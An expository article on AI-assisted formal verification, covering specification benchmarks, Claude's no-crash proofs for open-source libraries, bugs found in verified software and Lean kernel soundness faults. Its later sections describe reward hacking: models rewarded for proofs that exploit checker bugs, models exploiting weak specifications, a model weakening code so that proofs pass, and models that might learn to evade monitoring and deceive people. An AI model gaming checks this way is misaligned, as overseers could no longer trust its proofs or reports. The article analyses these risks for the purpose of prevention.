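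Acar and Goldweber let a language model answer such questions, but in an order that keeps its wrong refusals from letting violations through. Suppose the rule is that all requests to a payment service must be authenticated. A model proposes several formulas, and a solver sorts them by strictness. The strictest might require an encrypted connection on which both sides prove their identity, plus a signed token that permits payments. A looser one requires only the connection, and the loosest accepts any valid password or key. The search starts with a strict formula and moves to a looser one only if a model agrees that the additional cases still satisfy the rule. If card-industry standards require proof of permission to make payments, the model should refuse to move from the first formula to the second, which doesn't require the token. A violation can get through only if the model wrongly approves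 a move, since a wrong refusal just leaves the company with a stricter rule than it needs.

On 20 expert-reviewed security rules, this method never chose a formula that was too weak, while a majority vote among the candidates did so in 25% of cases. Without the ordering, the same model chose one that was too weak in 25% of cases and rejected every candidate in another 30%. The guarantee still depends on the model's approvals. Among 152 further rules, Acar and Goldweber confirmed that three formulas were too weak, but they inspected only the cases that another model had flagged, so there may be more.

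### Specifications that language models write

*CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) sets a very strict test. A model must read an English description of a programming task, write a Lean specification, and prove it equivalent to a hidden, human-written one. People spent an average of 25 minutes writing each of the 161 hidden specifications and another 15 reviewing it. Given ten minutes per task, the best system in 2025 proved equivalence for three of the 161 tasks.

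VERINA, a benchmark by Ye and colleagues, grades specifications less strictly. Its evaluator first tries to prove that the model's specification agrees with the reference, and runs tests if it can't. One task is to remove the item at position k from a list of n items, with positions counted from 0. The precondition should be k < n. If a model writes k < n − 1, a test with five items and k = 4 exposes the error. The stricter precondition makes the specification as a whole too weak, because the program no longer has to handle the last item. In 2025 the best model, OpenAI's o3, got 52.3% of the specifications right on a single attempt. Showing models a correct program hardly helped and sometimes made their specifications worse.

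The low scores on CLEVER turned out to come mainly from problems with the benchmark. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, a 2026 audit, repeated the test with newer agents and more time. On the first run, Claude Opus 4.6 proved only 59 of its 161 specifications equivalent to the hidden ones, but the audit counts 147 as valid. In 66 of the other 88 valid cases, the agent argued that the hidden specification was wrong, and in the remaining 22 that both were reasonable readings of the English. Over several runs, the three agents produced valid specifications for 87.0% to 98.8% of the tasks. The agents judged validity themselves, though the audit team inspected Claude's answers. The evidence about the hidden specifications is stronger, because CLEVER's creators reviewed the findings and accepted that 80 of the 161 were flawed.

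People and models made different errors. In 48 of the 80 flawed specifications, the person had misstated the idea in Lean. The most common mistake was to write "P and Q" instead of "if P, then Q". For example, "the list is not empty and the result is its largest item" cannot be satisfied when the list is empty. The errors in Claude's specifications were mostly missing conditions, which are harder to spot because the formula looks fine. The proofs revealed only about half of the flawed references, and Claude proved programs correct against 34 of them. Some proofs of equivalence were also worthless, because two specifications that no program can meet count as equivalent.

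Other low scores also need careful interpretation. Yang and colleagues had models write Rocq specifications for 164 tasks and then prove that each one accepts the correct examples, on average 756 per task. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best, with 28% passing every stage. But when it tried to prove the same thing about specifications written by human experts, it fully succeeded for only 30%. The test therefore measures the model's ability to find proofs at least as much as the quality of its specifications. The clearest failure was in syntax, as 36 of Gemini's 164 specifications did not compile.

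Models do worse when they have to describe a whole system. In *TLA+-Bench*, Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues (2026) tested them on TLA+, a language for describing how a system, such as a group of computers sharing data, changes step by step. The best model's specifications were correct 16% of the time, or 26% when it was given the names the checker expected, so naming explained some of the errors but not most of them. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) reports that only 8.6% of the specifications from 25 open-weight models passed the model checker, even with the best of four prompting methods.

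Feedback from a checker fixes the form of a specification more easily than its meaning. *Reparo* (2026) covers access policies, which determine who may read or change what. After automatic repair, checkers accepted 99–100% of the policies that models wrote. In one policy language, the policies also produced the expected decision in at least 98% of tests, but in another, Rego, they did so in only 76–80%. Most test cases in the first language depended on at most one condition, while more than a third of those in Rego depended on six or more.

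### From a leave policy to logical rules

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sells a service that checks a chatbot's answers against a company's written rules. AWS's *Create your Automated Reasoning policy* describes how to turn a document into formal rules. The company using the service first removes irrelevant text and rewrites vague passages. AWS's example of a clear rule grants parental leave to full-time staff who have worked for the company for at least 12 months without a break. The software cannot formalise a rule that leaves refunds to be decided "on a case-by-case basis".

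The service then extracts variables, such as how many months an employee has worked, and if-then rules that connect them. A quality report lists rules that contradict each other and variables that no rule uses. Reviewers also have to look for duplicates, such as two variables for months worked, and for statements that have lost their condition. If the software reduces the leave rule to "the employee is eligible", every employee becomes eligible. A second report links each rule to the sentences it came from and scores its accuracy, so the people who wrote the document can check the result without reading formal logic.

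Next, the company writes test questions with the answers it expects. AWS's *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy* explains that a failed test can mean that a rule is wrong or that the software mistranslated the question. Since June 2026 the service can also work out changes that make the rules pass the tests. This saves effort, but rules adjusted by software to fit a handful of tests may still be wrong for questions the tests don't cover.

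AWS's guide shows how easily errors can enter a formal rule. Its sample of a well-formed rule makes full-time employees eligible if they have *more than* 12 months of service, while the clear sentence has *at least* 12, so the result differs for an employee with exactly 12 months. The sample rule also doesn't exclude anyone, so a chatbot can tell someone with 9 months of service that they are eligible without contradicting it. Human readers assume that only the employees described in such a sentence are eligible, but the formula has to include that restriction explicitly.

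Amazon's delivery business used the service to review plans for electric vehicle charging points. According to AWS, an engineer used to spend about eight hours checking each plan against the electrical standards, including cable sizes and load calculations. Claude now extracts the figures from the plan, a solver checks them against the formal rules, and the review takes minutes. Engineers still decide edge cases and anything specific to a site. AWS claims that this leaves "no probabilistic uncertainty", but that is true only of the solver's step. If Claude misreads a 6 mm² cable as 16 mm², the solver will apply the rules correctly but approve the wrong size. AWS gives no error rates, so the case doesn't show how reliable the approach is.

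### Requirements about people and the physical world

Electrical standards suit this method better than traffic law does, because engineers have already turned most of their judgement into numbers. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) describes a system that translates English into formulas about sequences of events. It got 96–100% right on two carefully filtered sets of sentences; its developers removed 48% of the material in existing benchmarks because it was ambiguous or inconsistent. In traffic law, the main obstacle was vocabulary. If the law requires a "safe distance" and the formula can refer only to metres and speeds, someone has to decide how many metres are safe at each speed, in rain and in the dark.

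People have never written down much of what they want. A nurse may slow a painkiller pump when a patient seems unusually drowsy, but may not think to mention this when asked for a list of requirements. The nurse is more likely to mention it after watching a simulated night in which the pump meets every listed requirement while the patient becomes harder and harder to wake. A general-purpose model could easily generate hundreds of such nights, but the nurse can object only to what the simulation shows, so the simulation has to model drowsiness.

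Different people may also want incompatible things. Suppose pedestrians want delivery robots to stay at least 1.5 m away from them, and shops want every parcel to arrive within 30 minutes. If a group stands talking on a narrow pavement for an hour and there is no other route, no robot can meet both requirements. A solver can find this conflict before anyone builds the robot, but it can't determine which requirement should take priority. If a language model writes a compromise into the specification, it has made a political decision, possibly without anyone noticing.

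Somebody also has to choose the acceptable level of risk, as with the limit p in ARIA's harm specification. A limit can be looser than it sounds. If a hospital group runs 1,000 pumps around the clock, they accumulate 8.76 million hours of use a year, so a limit of one overdose per million hours permits about nine overdoses annually. To permit only one per decade, the limit would have to be about one in 88 million hours.

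Stricter limits usually have drawbacks. Suppose that lowering the pump's cap from 10 mL to 8 mL would prevent one overdose a year but leave 200 more patients in serious pain. Data and a good world model can supply those two figures, but no proof can show which cap is better. Patients, nurses and the hospital's insurer may all disagree, so the hospital or a regulator has to decide whose preference counts. People will probably choose more sensibly between consequences like these than between two values of p.

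### Will specification remain the bottleneck?

Like Kleppmann, Lahiri expects specifications to be the main difficulty as code and proofs become easier to produce, because only the user can confirm that a specification is right. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) treats this dependence on the user as inherent to the problem, so better tools won't remove it. It proposes a formal language close enough to English for users to read and approve. On this view, a stronger prover can make matters worse by producing more certified software than anyone has time to compare with what people wanted.

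The opposing view is that models can do much of this work too. The audit of CLEVER supports this view, because the agents found errors in half of the specifications people had written and reviewed. Models can also list the possible readings of a request, but this doesn't solve the problem by itself. For 105 of the CLEVER tasks, Claude produced 290 candidate specifications, and only 15 matched the hidden ones, partly because many of the hidden specifications were flawed.

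Users of a large system would also have to check only the property they want the whole system to have and the assumptions behind it, not every internal specification. If a model writes specifications for 500 internal functions and proves that together they imply this overall property, a mistake in one of them cannot make the property false. At worst, the proof fails or the program does unnecessary work.

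The optimistic view is therefore convincing for software whose purpose fits in a few clear sentences. VERINA's task descriptions have a median length of 110 words, and people had already rewritten them to remove ambiguities. Nobody has yet written a comparably clear description for the drowsy patient or the crowded pavement, and the people who could write one may disagree about what it should say.

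## Proofs for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries

Some requirements are so simple that people rarely disagree about them, such as that a program should not crash, whatever data it receives. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude has proved a version of this requirement for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. Anthropic did the work with Theorem, a company that specialises in program verification.

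### Twenty person-years for one kernel

The best-known program verified by hand is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls memory and keeps programs apart. It has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembler (Klein, 2009). Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, verified 7,500 of the lines of C but not the assembler or the code that starts the kernel. The group wrote 200,000 lines of proof by hand for the proof assistant Isabelle.

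Published figures for the effort differ because they cover different work. Trustworthy Systems puts everything from design to proof at about 25 person-years, including research into new tools. The proof took about 20 of these, and Lin (2026), in *Paper Notes*, puts the proof work specific to seL4 at about 11. At 1,700 working hours a year, 20 person-years is four and a half hours per verified line of C.

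This effort proved that the kernel's C code does exactly what its specification requires in every situation, which means, among other things, that the kernel does not crash. The first proof still relied on the compiler. The blog microkerneldude points out that a compiler may have bugs, and that its developers may interpret the rules of C differently from the kernel's developers. The seL4 team later closed this gap by proving that the compiled code does what the C code does. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, also describes a proof that the kernel limits which programs can access what. The seL4 project notes that some of these properties hold only on certain processors and in certain configurations.

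DARPA's HACMS programme ran from 2012 to 2017 and produced verified software that withstood expert attackers. Ammann writes in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* that the programme built flight-control software, including software for a manned helicopter.

Neither project made verification common, mainly because proofs take so much work to write. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) reports that the proofs for CompCert, a verified C compiler, are eight times as long as the compiler itself. seL4 has about 27 lines of proof for each verified line of C.

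### From a fuzz test to a theorem

Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of random inputs and watching for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project does this continuously for open-source libraries. Each library needs a fuzz harness, a short program that takes a string of bytes and passes it to the library. For an image library, the harness might decode the bytes as a picture and then free the memory.

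A fuzz harness already contains a specification, namely that every run should end normally. A fuzzer checks this for one input at a time. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, explain how Anthropic and Theorem turned it into a theorem about all inputs below a size limit. It has roughly this form:

The harness ends normally on every input smaller than 64 MB, under every operating system behavior that the model allows.

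A byte has 256 possible values, so the number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits. Ending normally means the program doesn't crash, run forever, break the rules for using memory or fail an assertion, a check the programmer wrote into the code.

A program can make an error without stopping. For example, it may read one byte past the end of a list and carry on with the wrong data. The team therefore compiled the C and C++ libraries with two standard tools, AddressSanitizer and UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer. These tools insert checks that crash the program when it accesses memory wrongly or does something the language leaves undefined. With these checks, a proof that the program never crashes also rules out the silent errors that the checks detect.

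Some harnesses test more than this. For example, a harness may compress its input, decompress the result and crash on purpose if it differs from the original. A proof that this harness never crashes is also a proof that

decompress(compress(x)) = x, for every x below the limit.

(A "compressor" that returns its input unchanged would pass too, so this is still a partial specification.)

Software generates the theorem from the compiled harness, so nobody has to write it by hand or explain what the library is for. The libraries' developers had already done most of the specification work when they wrote their tests.

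Fuzz tests are useful as a source of theorems because a fuzz harness doesn't specify a particular input or answer, so its requirement makes sense for every input. An ordinary test might check that a program divides 17 units into three doses of 5 with 2 left over, and proving that adds nothing to running the test. Tests written for Hypothesis, the tool that Hatfield-Dodds maintains, often have the same general form as fuzz tests and might be a source of further theorems.

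### A world model of a computer

The world model for these theorems describes a processor and an operating system. The team compiled each library and its harness into one program for RISC-V, an open standard for processors. The program contains all the code it needs, so its behaviour depends only on its own instructions, the processor and Linux. Theorem supplied formal descriptions of the processor and Linux.

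The processor model treats the computer as a state that changes one instruction at a time. The state consists of the contents of memory and the processor's registers, and the address of the next instruction. An addition instruction, for example, puts the sum of the numbers in two registers into a third and moves on to the next address. A proof about the program follows these changes, using induction to handle loops.

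The model of Linux does not fully specify how Linux behaves. When a program asks for more memory, for example, it may receive it at one address or another. The proof must show that the program handles every response the model permits, including a refusal if the model allows one, just as the self-driving car had to allow for every way the driver ahead might brake.

By proving properties of the machine code, the team removed the compiler from the trusted base, as the seL4 team had done. It also did not need a formal description of C or C++, which are both much more complicated than RISC-V.

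*Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026) takes a different approach to CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code. Python has no precise written definition, so AI agents copied CPython's functions into Lean line by line. They tested each copy against the real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about it. The agents have produced 613,318 lines of Lean, and 4,071 functions have passed review by a second agent. The work covers 16% of CPython and has led to 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for bugs that can crash Python or corrupt its memory. But the theorems are about the copies, and only tests connect a copy to the original, so a proof may be wrong about CPython on rare inputs where the two differ, which are the cases proofs are supposed to catch.

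The theorems about the 123 libraries do not have this weakness, because they describe the compiled program itself. But most phones and PCs have ARM or x86 processors, so the copies of the libraries that people usually run consist of different instructions. Anyone who relies on the proof when running one of those copies has to trust the compiler again.

The model also covers only single-threaded programs, which do one thing at a time. The theorems therefore do not address the many bugs that occur when two parts of a program run simultaneously and change the same data.

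### What Claude proved and Rocq checked

Claude wrote the proofs in Rocq, whose kernel checked them against the generated theorems. The proofs cover 239 entry points, meaning fuzz harnesses, in the 123 libraries, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The work took a few weeks. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), and would make a stack of paper about 450 metres high if printed like the seL4 proof.

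Nobody needs to read the stack. According to Lim and colleagues, a typical proof has about 600,000 lines, and people have to trust only three other things:

- The harness and the theorem must express what people mean by correct behaviour.
- The models of RISC-V and Linux must match real processors and the real operating system.
- Rocq must be sound, as must the compiler, operating system and hardware it runs on. (Proof checkers have had faults of their own.)

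Outsiders can recheck any proof Anthropic publishes. EconoTimes reports that the company is releasing proofs for programs that needed no changes, specifications for programs it could not verify, and trusted components that were not public before. In November, Lim and colleagues counted 32 libraries with public proofs, about a quarter of the 123.

### How a failed proof exposes a bug

If a program can crash, the theorem about it is false, and an attempt to prove it will get stuck. The place where the proof gets stuck often points to the bug. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* mentions a bug in which a counter fell below zero during decompression and could make the program write outside its allotted memory.

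Such a bug might work as follows. A decompressor keeps a counter of the free bytes left in its output buffer and subtracts the size of each chunk it writes. Suppose 3 bytes are free and the next chunk has 8. Many counters cannot hold negative numbers, so they wrap around. In a 32-bit counter, 3 − 8 gives 4,294,967,291, and the program now has permission to write four billion bytes into a full buffer. To prove that the program is safe, Claude would need an invariant such as

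bytes written + bytes free = size of the buffer.

It would also have to show that no chunk is larger than the free space. It can't do that for this program, as the numbers 3 and 8 illustrate.

Claude found hundreds of bugs in this way. The others that RBC-Ukraine lists include one in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files, and one in an image decoder that appears only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory. Fuzzers are unlikely to reach a bug like that. The size limit matters because a similar bug that needed 70 MB of input would be outside the theorem. The team can raise the limit, but must then regenerate the theorem and repeat the proof.

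After finding a bug, Claude changed the library's code, and the software generated a new theorem about the repaired program for Claude to prove. Claude could have cheated, for example by making a decoder reject every picture so that it would never crash. To discourage this, Anthropic and Theorem penalised changes to the code, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a change affects, and logged and audited every change.

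The extra credit is the most interesting of these measures. For example, a proof that a repair affects only pictures with impossible dimensions would rule out the decoder that rejects everything. It would also help the library's maintainers decide whether to accept the repair. The guarantee applies to a program that hardly anyone runs until the maintainers accept the repair and users install the new version.

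### One route through a library

Lim and colleagues at the National University of Singapore, who have developed fuzzing methods for over a decade, object that a fuzz harness is a poor specification. People write harnesses to push random data through a library quickly, so a harness usually makes one fixed series of calls. The proof then covers only that series, not the other ways programs use the library.

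They illustrate this with a small library that opens a stream of data, reads from it and closes it. Each read should return at most the data that remains, but the code mistakenly limits it to the size of the whole stream. The fuzz harness opens a stream, reads once and closes it. On a first read, the remaining data is the whole stream, so the harness never crashes and the theorem is true. But if another program opens a 64-byte stream and reads 40 bytes twice, only 24 bytes remain for the second read, which runs 16 bytes past the end.

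Real harnesses are often this narrow. cJSON is a library of about 4,000 lines for reading and writing JSON, a common text format for data. Its fuzz harness calls only 6.5% of the functions the library offers to other programs. The average across the 29 libraries Lim and colleagues examined was 22.1%.

These percentages probably understate what the proofs cover. They include only the functions that the harness calls by name, but a single call to a function that reads a file may run thousands of lines of other code. An attacker who can only send a malicious file will mostly reach the same code. The objection still matters in practice, because Lim and colleagues found new bugs when they fuzzed the libraries with broader harnesses.

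In these broader harnesses, called verification harnesses, the input determines the series of calls. For example, one input might produce "open, read 40 bytes, read 40 bytes, close". The harness skips calls that break the library's rules, such as reading from a closed stream, because a crash would then be the caller's fault. If such a harness can never crash, no program that follows the rules can crash the library through the calls the harness covers.

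AI agents worked out the rules from each library's code and documentation and wrote the harnesses, which the researchers then reviewed. The new harnesses call 89.3% of a library's functions on average, and all of cJSON's. Lim and colleagues have not proved that the new harnesses never crash. They published them as challenges for others and expect the proofs to be harder. A proof about the old harness can follow one series of calls from a fresh start, but the new harnesses allow any number of calls, so a proof needs an invariant that every call preserves. In the example, the invariant is that the reading position never passes the end of the stream.

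Some of the specification work that the fuzz tests did not require is also needed again, because somebody has to decide which calls are legal. A mistake in that decision can hide a bug. If an agent wrongly concluded that programs may read from each stream only once, the harness would skip the second read and the faulty library would pass again.

### Effort per line

| | seL4 | The 123 libraries |
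|---|---|---|
| What the proof covers | 7,500 lines of C | Whatever code 239 fuzz harnesses reach |
| Property | The kernel does exactly what its specification describes | The harness ends normally on inputs under 64 MB |
| Compiler | Trusted at first, later verified for some configurations | Not trusted for the RISC-V program |
| Length of proof | 200,000 lines | 180 million lines |
| Written by | People | Claude |
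| Time | About 20 person-years | A few weeks |

Human effort per line has clearly fallen a great deal, although nobody has measured it precisely. The 29 libraries that Lim and colleagues examined contain about a million lines of code, and Anthropic's report has 15 authors. If the fuzz harnesses reach only a tenth of that code, and all 15 authors worked on the project full-time for six weeks, it took about two minutes of human work per line, compared with four and a half hours for seL4. Including the other 94 libraries would lower the figure further. This estimate leaves out whatever earlier work Theorem put into its models of RISC-V and Linux, but these are reusable, as were many of the tools that the seL4 team built.

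The estimate also leaves out computing, which has replaced most of the human labour. Lim and colleagues list the cost of generating proofs among the problems still to solve. RBC-Ukraine reports that Anthropic expects better models and the reuse of proofs to lower this cost substantially. Libraries often share components, so a shared one doesn't need to be verified from scratch each time.

The proofs have grown even though the work per line of code has shrunk. If cJSON's proof has the typical 600,000 lines, it has 150 lines of proof for each line of code. That is more than five times the ratio for seL4, and it proves a much weaker property. The proofs are longer partly because they cover machine code, where one line of C becomes several instructions and the sanitizers add more. People also have little reason to shorten a proof that only a machine will read.

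The comparison with seL4 therefore mixes two changes, since the proofs take less work and the theorem is also easier. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* offers a cleaner comparison, though for a smaller task. The company proved that every transaction its payment network accepts can cover its fees, which concerns what the system should do and not only whether it crashes. The Rocq proof took four person-weeks by hand in July 2025, and the company now thinks AI agents could do more than 95% of that work. This is a guess by people who know the proof well, not a measurement, but it suggests that AI can reduce the work even when the property isn't chosen for being easy to prove.

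### Requirements that no fuzz test contains

A library can pass every crash test and still do something dangerous. Anthropic recently found a flaw in Caliptra, a component that is supposed to ensure that a chip runs only approved firmware. The flaw could let the chip run unverified firmware, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026). A program can make this mistake without crashing, so a proof that it never crashes would not rule the mistake out, and the specification also has to state which firmware counts as approved.

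Anthropic's experiments on such logic bugs suggest how much a specification helps. The researchers asked Claude Mythos 5 to find 21 known bugs in old versions of software, mostly for databases, images and compression. In one method, the model wrote an informal proof that the code was correct. It found 8 of the bugs when it had to work out for itself what rule the code should obey, and all 21 when the researchers supplied the rule. Some of the improvement comes from knowing where to look, because the supplied rule was the one that the bug broke. Fuzzing with the help of a language model found none of the bugs without the rules and one with them.

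This is a problem for companies that want to verify whole applications. In *Cyber Defence*, Metz describes several such start-ups, including one co-founded by Clark Barrett, who helped develop Reluplex. Barrett compares the opportunity to AI's recent successes in mathematics. Metz points out that somebody must first specify how an application should behave, and that its designers cannot foresee everything that will happen once people use it.

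In principle, engineers could reuse tests for physical systems as well. The makers of the warehouse robot might already have a test that places the robot at a random position in a simulator, lets the neural network drive, and reports an error if the robot hits the wall. Software could turn this test into a theorem about every position and every decision the network might make. But the theorem would be about the simulator, so it would not cover icy floors unless the simulator modeled them.

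The model of RISC-V is easier to trust because manufacturers design their chips to follow the published standard. The proofs for all 123 libraries also use the same model, so checking it benefits every proof. Warehouse floors follow no published standard, and engineers would have to measure the brakes again in every new warehouse.

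## Errors found in verified software and in proof checkers

Testers have found bugs in verified software. Most have been in unverified code or assumptions that the proof relied on, but a few have been in the proof checker itself.

### A compression library rewritten in Lean

Countless programs use zlib, a library written in C, to compress data. In early 2026 Kim Morrison of the Lean Focused Research Organization, the non-profit that develops Lean, had Claude convert it to Lean. Claude had no special training in proving theorems. De Moura describes four steps:

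1. Claude wrote a readable Lean version of zlib's format, including DEFLATE, the compression method at its core.
2. The Lean version passed the C library's existing tests.
3. Claude proved the main properties as theorems.
4. Work began on a faster version and a proof that it always gives the same results. This step was unfinished when de Moura wrote in February.

People did little of the work. Morrison began with what de Moura, in an interview with The Peterman Post, called a "very complicated prompt", and guided the AI only minimally after that. De Moura does not say how many lines of code and proof it produced. The main theorem about the new library, lean-zip, is

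decompress(compress(x, level)) = x,

for every x smaller than 1 GiB (2^30 bytes) and every compression level.

The size limit comes from Lean's requirement that functions eventually stop, not from compression. An easy way to meet this requirement is to give a function "fuel", a counter that falls at each step and ends the run at zero. The proof then has to show that the fuel never runs out too early, and Claude picked an amount that is enough for files below 1 GiB. De Moura thinks a human engineer would probably have removed the limit.

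A more important restriction is that the theorem covers only files produced by lean-zip's own compressor, so it gives no guarantee about what happens when an attacker sends the decompressor a file that no compressor wrote.

### What 105 million test runs found

Kiran Gopinathan tested this in April 2026, as described in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. Gopinathan deleted the theorems and documentation from a copy of lean-zip, so that Claude would not give up on finding bugs in code it knew to be verified, and told Claude to attack it. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, or 105.8 million runs, and wrote 48 malicious files modelled on known flaws in zlib. It found two faults:

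- **In unproved code.** The part of lean-zip that opens ZIP archives has no theorems. It reads from the file how much compressed data to expect and asks for that much memory without checking the figure. A file of 156 bytes that announces several exabytes makes the program run out of memory and crash.
- **In Lean's runtime.** The runtime is the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on, for example to reserve memory. For n bytes of data it reserves 24 + n bytes. Its 64-bit numbers wrap around at 2^64, so for n = 2^64 − 1 it reserves only 23 bytes, and the program may then write far more than that into them. The fault was in every version of Lean 4 at the time.

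Claude found no memory errors in the proved code. This is limited evidence that the proofs helped, because Lean prevents most such errors even in programs without theorems. The archive code had no memory errors of its own either.

The same kind of file triggers both faults. Comparing the announced size with the real size would have protected lean-zip from both, but it would not have protected other Lean programs. The theorem describes the program as a mathematical function and does not cover how a computer runs it, much as the ACAS Xu proofs did not account for rounding. The proofs for the 123 libraries are stronger here because they cover the machine code.

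### Sixteen bugs in three distributed systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) is the best-known study of errors in verified software. In a distributed system, several computers work on shared data and have to stay consistent even when messages get lost or a machine fails. The researchers reviewed and tested three such systems with machine-checked proofs, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers.

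That number can give the wrong impression. When members of a mailing list on system safety discussed the study, Faria (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, added what an earlier message had left out. Fonseca and colleagues had spent more than eight months looking specifically for bugs in the protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate, and had found none. The bugs had three kinds of causes:

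- The specification was wrong. Lecture notes from MIT, MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, point out that a specification may promise too little or too much, for example about whether a request takes effect at most once. Suppose a customer withdraws £50, gets no reply and tries again. If the specification doesn't limit the request to one withdrawal, a verified bank server may pay out twice.
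- The shim layer was wrong. This is the unverified code between the proved program and the operating system. A proof may assume that each message arrives whole or not at all, while the shim cuts off long ones.
- An auxiliary tool was wrong. A script that runs the verifier might, for instance, report success after the verifier has crashed.

Eight months without a protocol bug is better evidence for proofs than the night of fuzzing, because no programming language alone can rule out protocol mistakes. Gopinathan cites a similar 2011 result for CompCert, the verified C compiler. Researchers who tested it found bugs in its unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation passes.

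Proofs can also contain mistakes that nobody notices. According to de Moura, a group at the National University of Singapore found an inconsistency in an earlier verification of Rabia, a protocol that computers use to reach agreement. The earlier work had used two separate tools, but neither revealed it. The group found the inconsistency when they verified the protocol again in Veil, a tool built on Lean.

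### Why the kernel should be small

All of these results assume that the checker accepts only valid proofs. Lean represents a statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type, just as 7 is an object of the type "whole number". A proof of "if P, then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. When someone applies this function to an object, the checker must confirm that the object is a proof of P. Otherwise, someone could apply the function to the number 7 and get a "proof" of Q.

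Lean's kernel checks its proofs. *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes the kernel as the minimum machinery needed to construct the expressions of Lean's logic and check them. De Moura wants it to have only a few thousand lines, so that a person can audit all of it. Bugs in tactics can't make a false theorem pass, but a single bug in the kernel can make every statement provable. For example, if the kernel accepts a proof that 0 = 1, multiplying both sides by the number of overdoses a pump has delivered gives a proof that this number is 0.

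Other proof assistants besides Lean have had such bugs. The Machine Logic blog post *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that people have found them in Isabelle, the proof assistant used for seL4, and in many others.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, made with the help of AI, that the Collatz conjecture is false. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. For example, 6 leads to 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Lean's kernel accepted the proof, and so did nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust. Openwall (2026), which publishes security notices, reports that the proof contained no placeholders and that Lean's list of the axioms used in the proof was empty.

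The Lean developers explained the fault in a postmortem, which skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The fault was in how the kernel processed definitions in which a new type appears inside another type. For example, a family tree can be defined as a person and a list of smaller family trees, which puts the type "family tree" inside the type "list". To process such a definition, the kernel creates a special version of the outer type. Some types have a parameter that does not appear in any of their data, and the special version left such parameters out. The kernel therefore never checked the expressions supplied for them, and an invalid one could lead to a proof of a contradiction.

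Lean's front end, which translates what people write into the kernel's language, does check these parameters. To exploit the fault, someone had to bypass the front end with a metaprogram, which is code inside a Lean file that can send definitions straight to the kernel. The developers call the fault an error in the implementation, not in Lean's underlying theory.

Nanoda did check the parameters, but it had an unrelated bug. When an expression picked out one part of a larger object, nanoda didn't verify the name of the object's type. Because of this bug, nanoda accepted the invalid expression that Lean's kernel never checked. Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug a week before the Lean developers learned of theirs, so the current version of nanoda would have rejected the proof. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI had read the report about nanoda.

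On 28 July Gopinathan reduced the proof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. The developers had a fix within an hour and released a new version the same day.

Ordinary mathematical proofs were at little risk, because they go through the front end. The fault mattered to people who accept proofs from untrusted sources, including AI. Comparator, a tool that builds a submitted proof in isolation, was supposed to protect them, but Lean (2026) acknowledges that the fault could be exploited even when they used it. The fault also affected lean4lean, another kernel, because its programmers had copied this part from the official one. Openwall warns that a malicious software component could have passed false results on to systems that rely on Lean.

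More faults came to light around the same time. Patrick Hulin had found one using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the developers fixed it on 22 July. According to Lean (2026), this fault did not affect users of comparator. Lean lists further kernel repairs in a later release, some for faults that comparator would miss unless a second kernel also checked the proof.

### How training can reward a broken proof

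Developers train models to prove theorems by rewarding them when the checker accepts a proof. Suppose a model makes a million attempts at very hard theorems. One attempt in 1,000 gives a valid proof, and one in 10,000 happens to use a trick that makes the kernel accept anything. About 1,000 valid proofs and 100 tricks earn a reward. If the model learns to imitate its rewarded attempts, the share of tricks rises from 0.01% of all attempts to about 9%. In the next million attempts, the checker accepts roughly 91,000 tricks and 900 valid proofs, so 99% of the rewards go to tricks.

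The model would also get better at writing valid proofs, which would slow its learning to trick the checker. But some practice theorems are false as stated, as the benchmarks showed, and the model can earn a reward for those only if the checker accepts an invalid proof. Tan's Dafny models had learned to exploit weak specifications in much the same way.

*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a 2026 post by two experts, Max and Thomas, describes a $256 bet. Max bets that within a year someone will publish a flawed AI-written Lean proof that passes comparator, and that experienced Lean programmers discussing it will need at least 48 hours to find the flaw. Max expects models to cheat because trained models have regularly done so. OpenAI has reported several kernel faults, and Max says it is unclear whether people looked for them or models found them while trying to earn rewards.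 A model trained to get past both the kernel and the developers' monitoring might also become good at deceiving people.

Thomas, who writes metaprograms for Lean's mathematical library, also expects models to cheat but thinks experts will catch them quickly. Tricks tend to be fragile. For example, Lean's front end rejects the invalid definition from the Collatz proof if it is written out as ordinary Lean text, and a program could run this test on every definition in a suspicious proof. Thomas worries more about a small trick inside an enormous proof.

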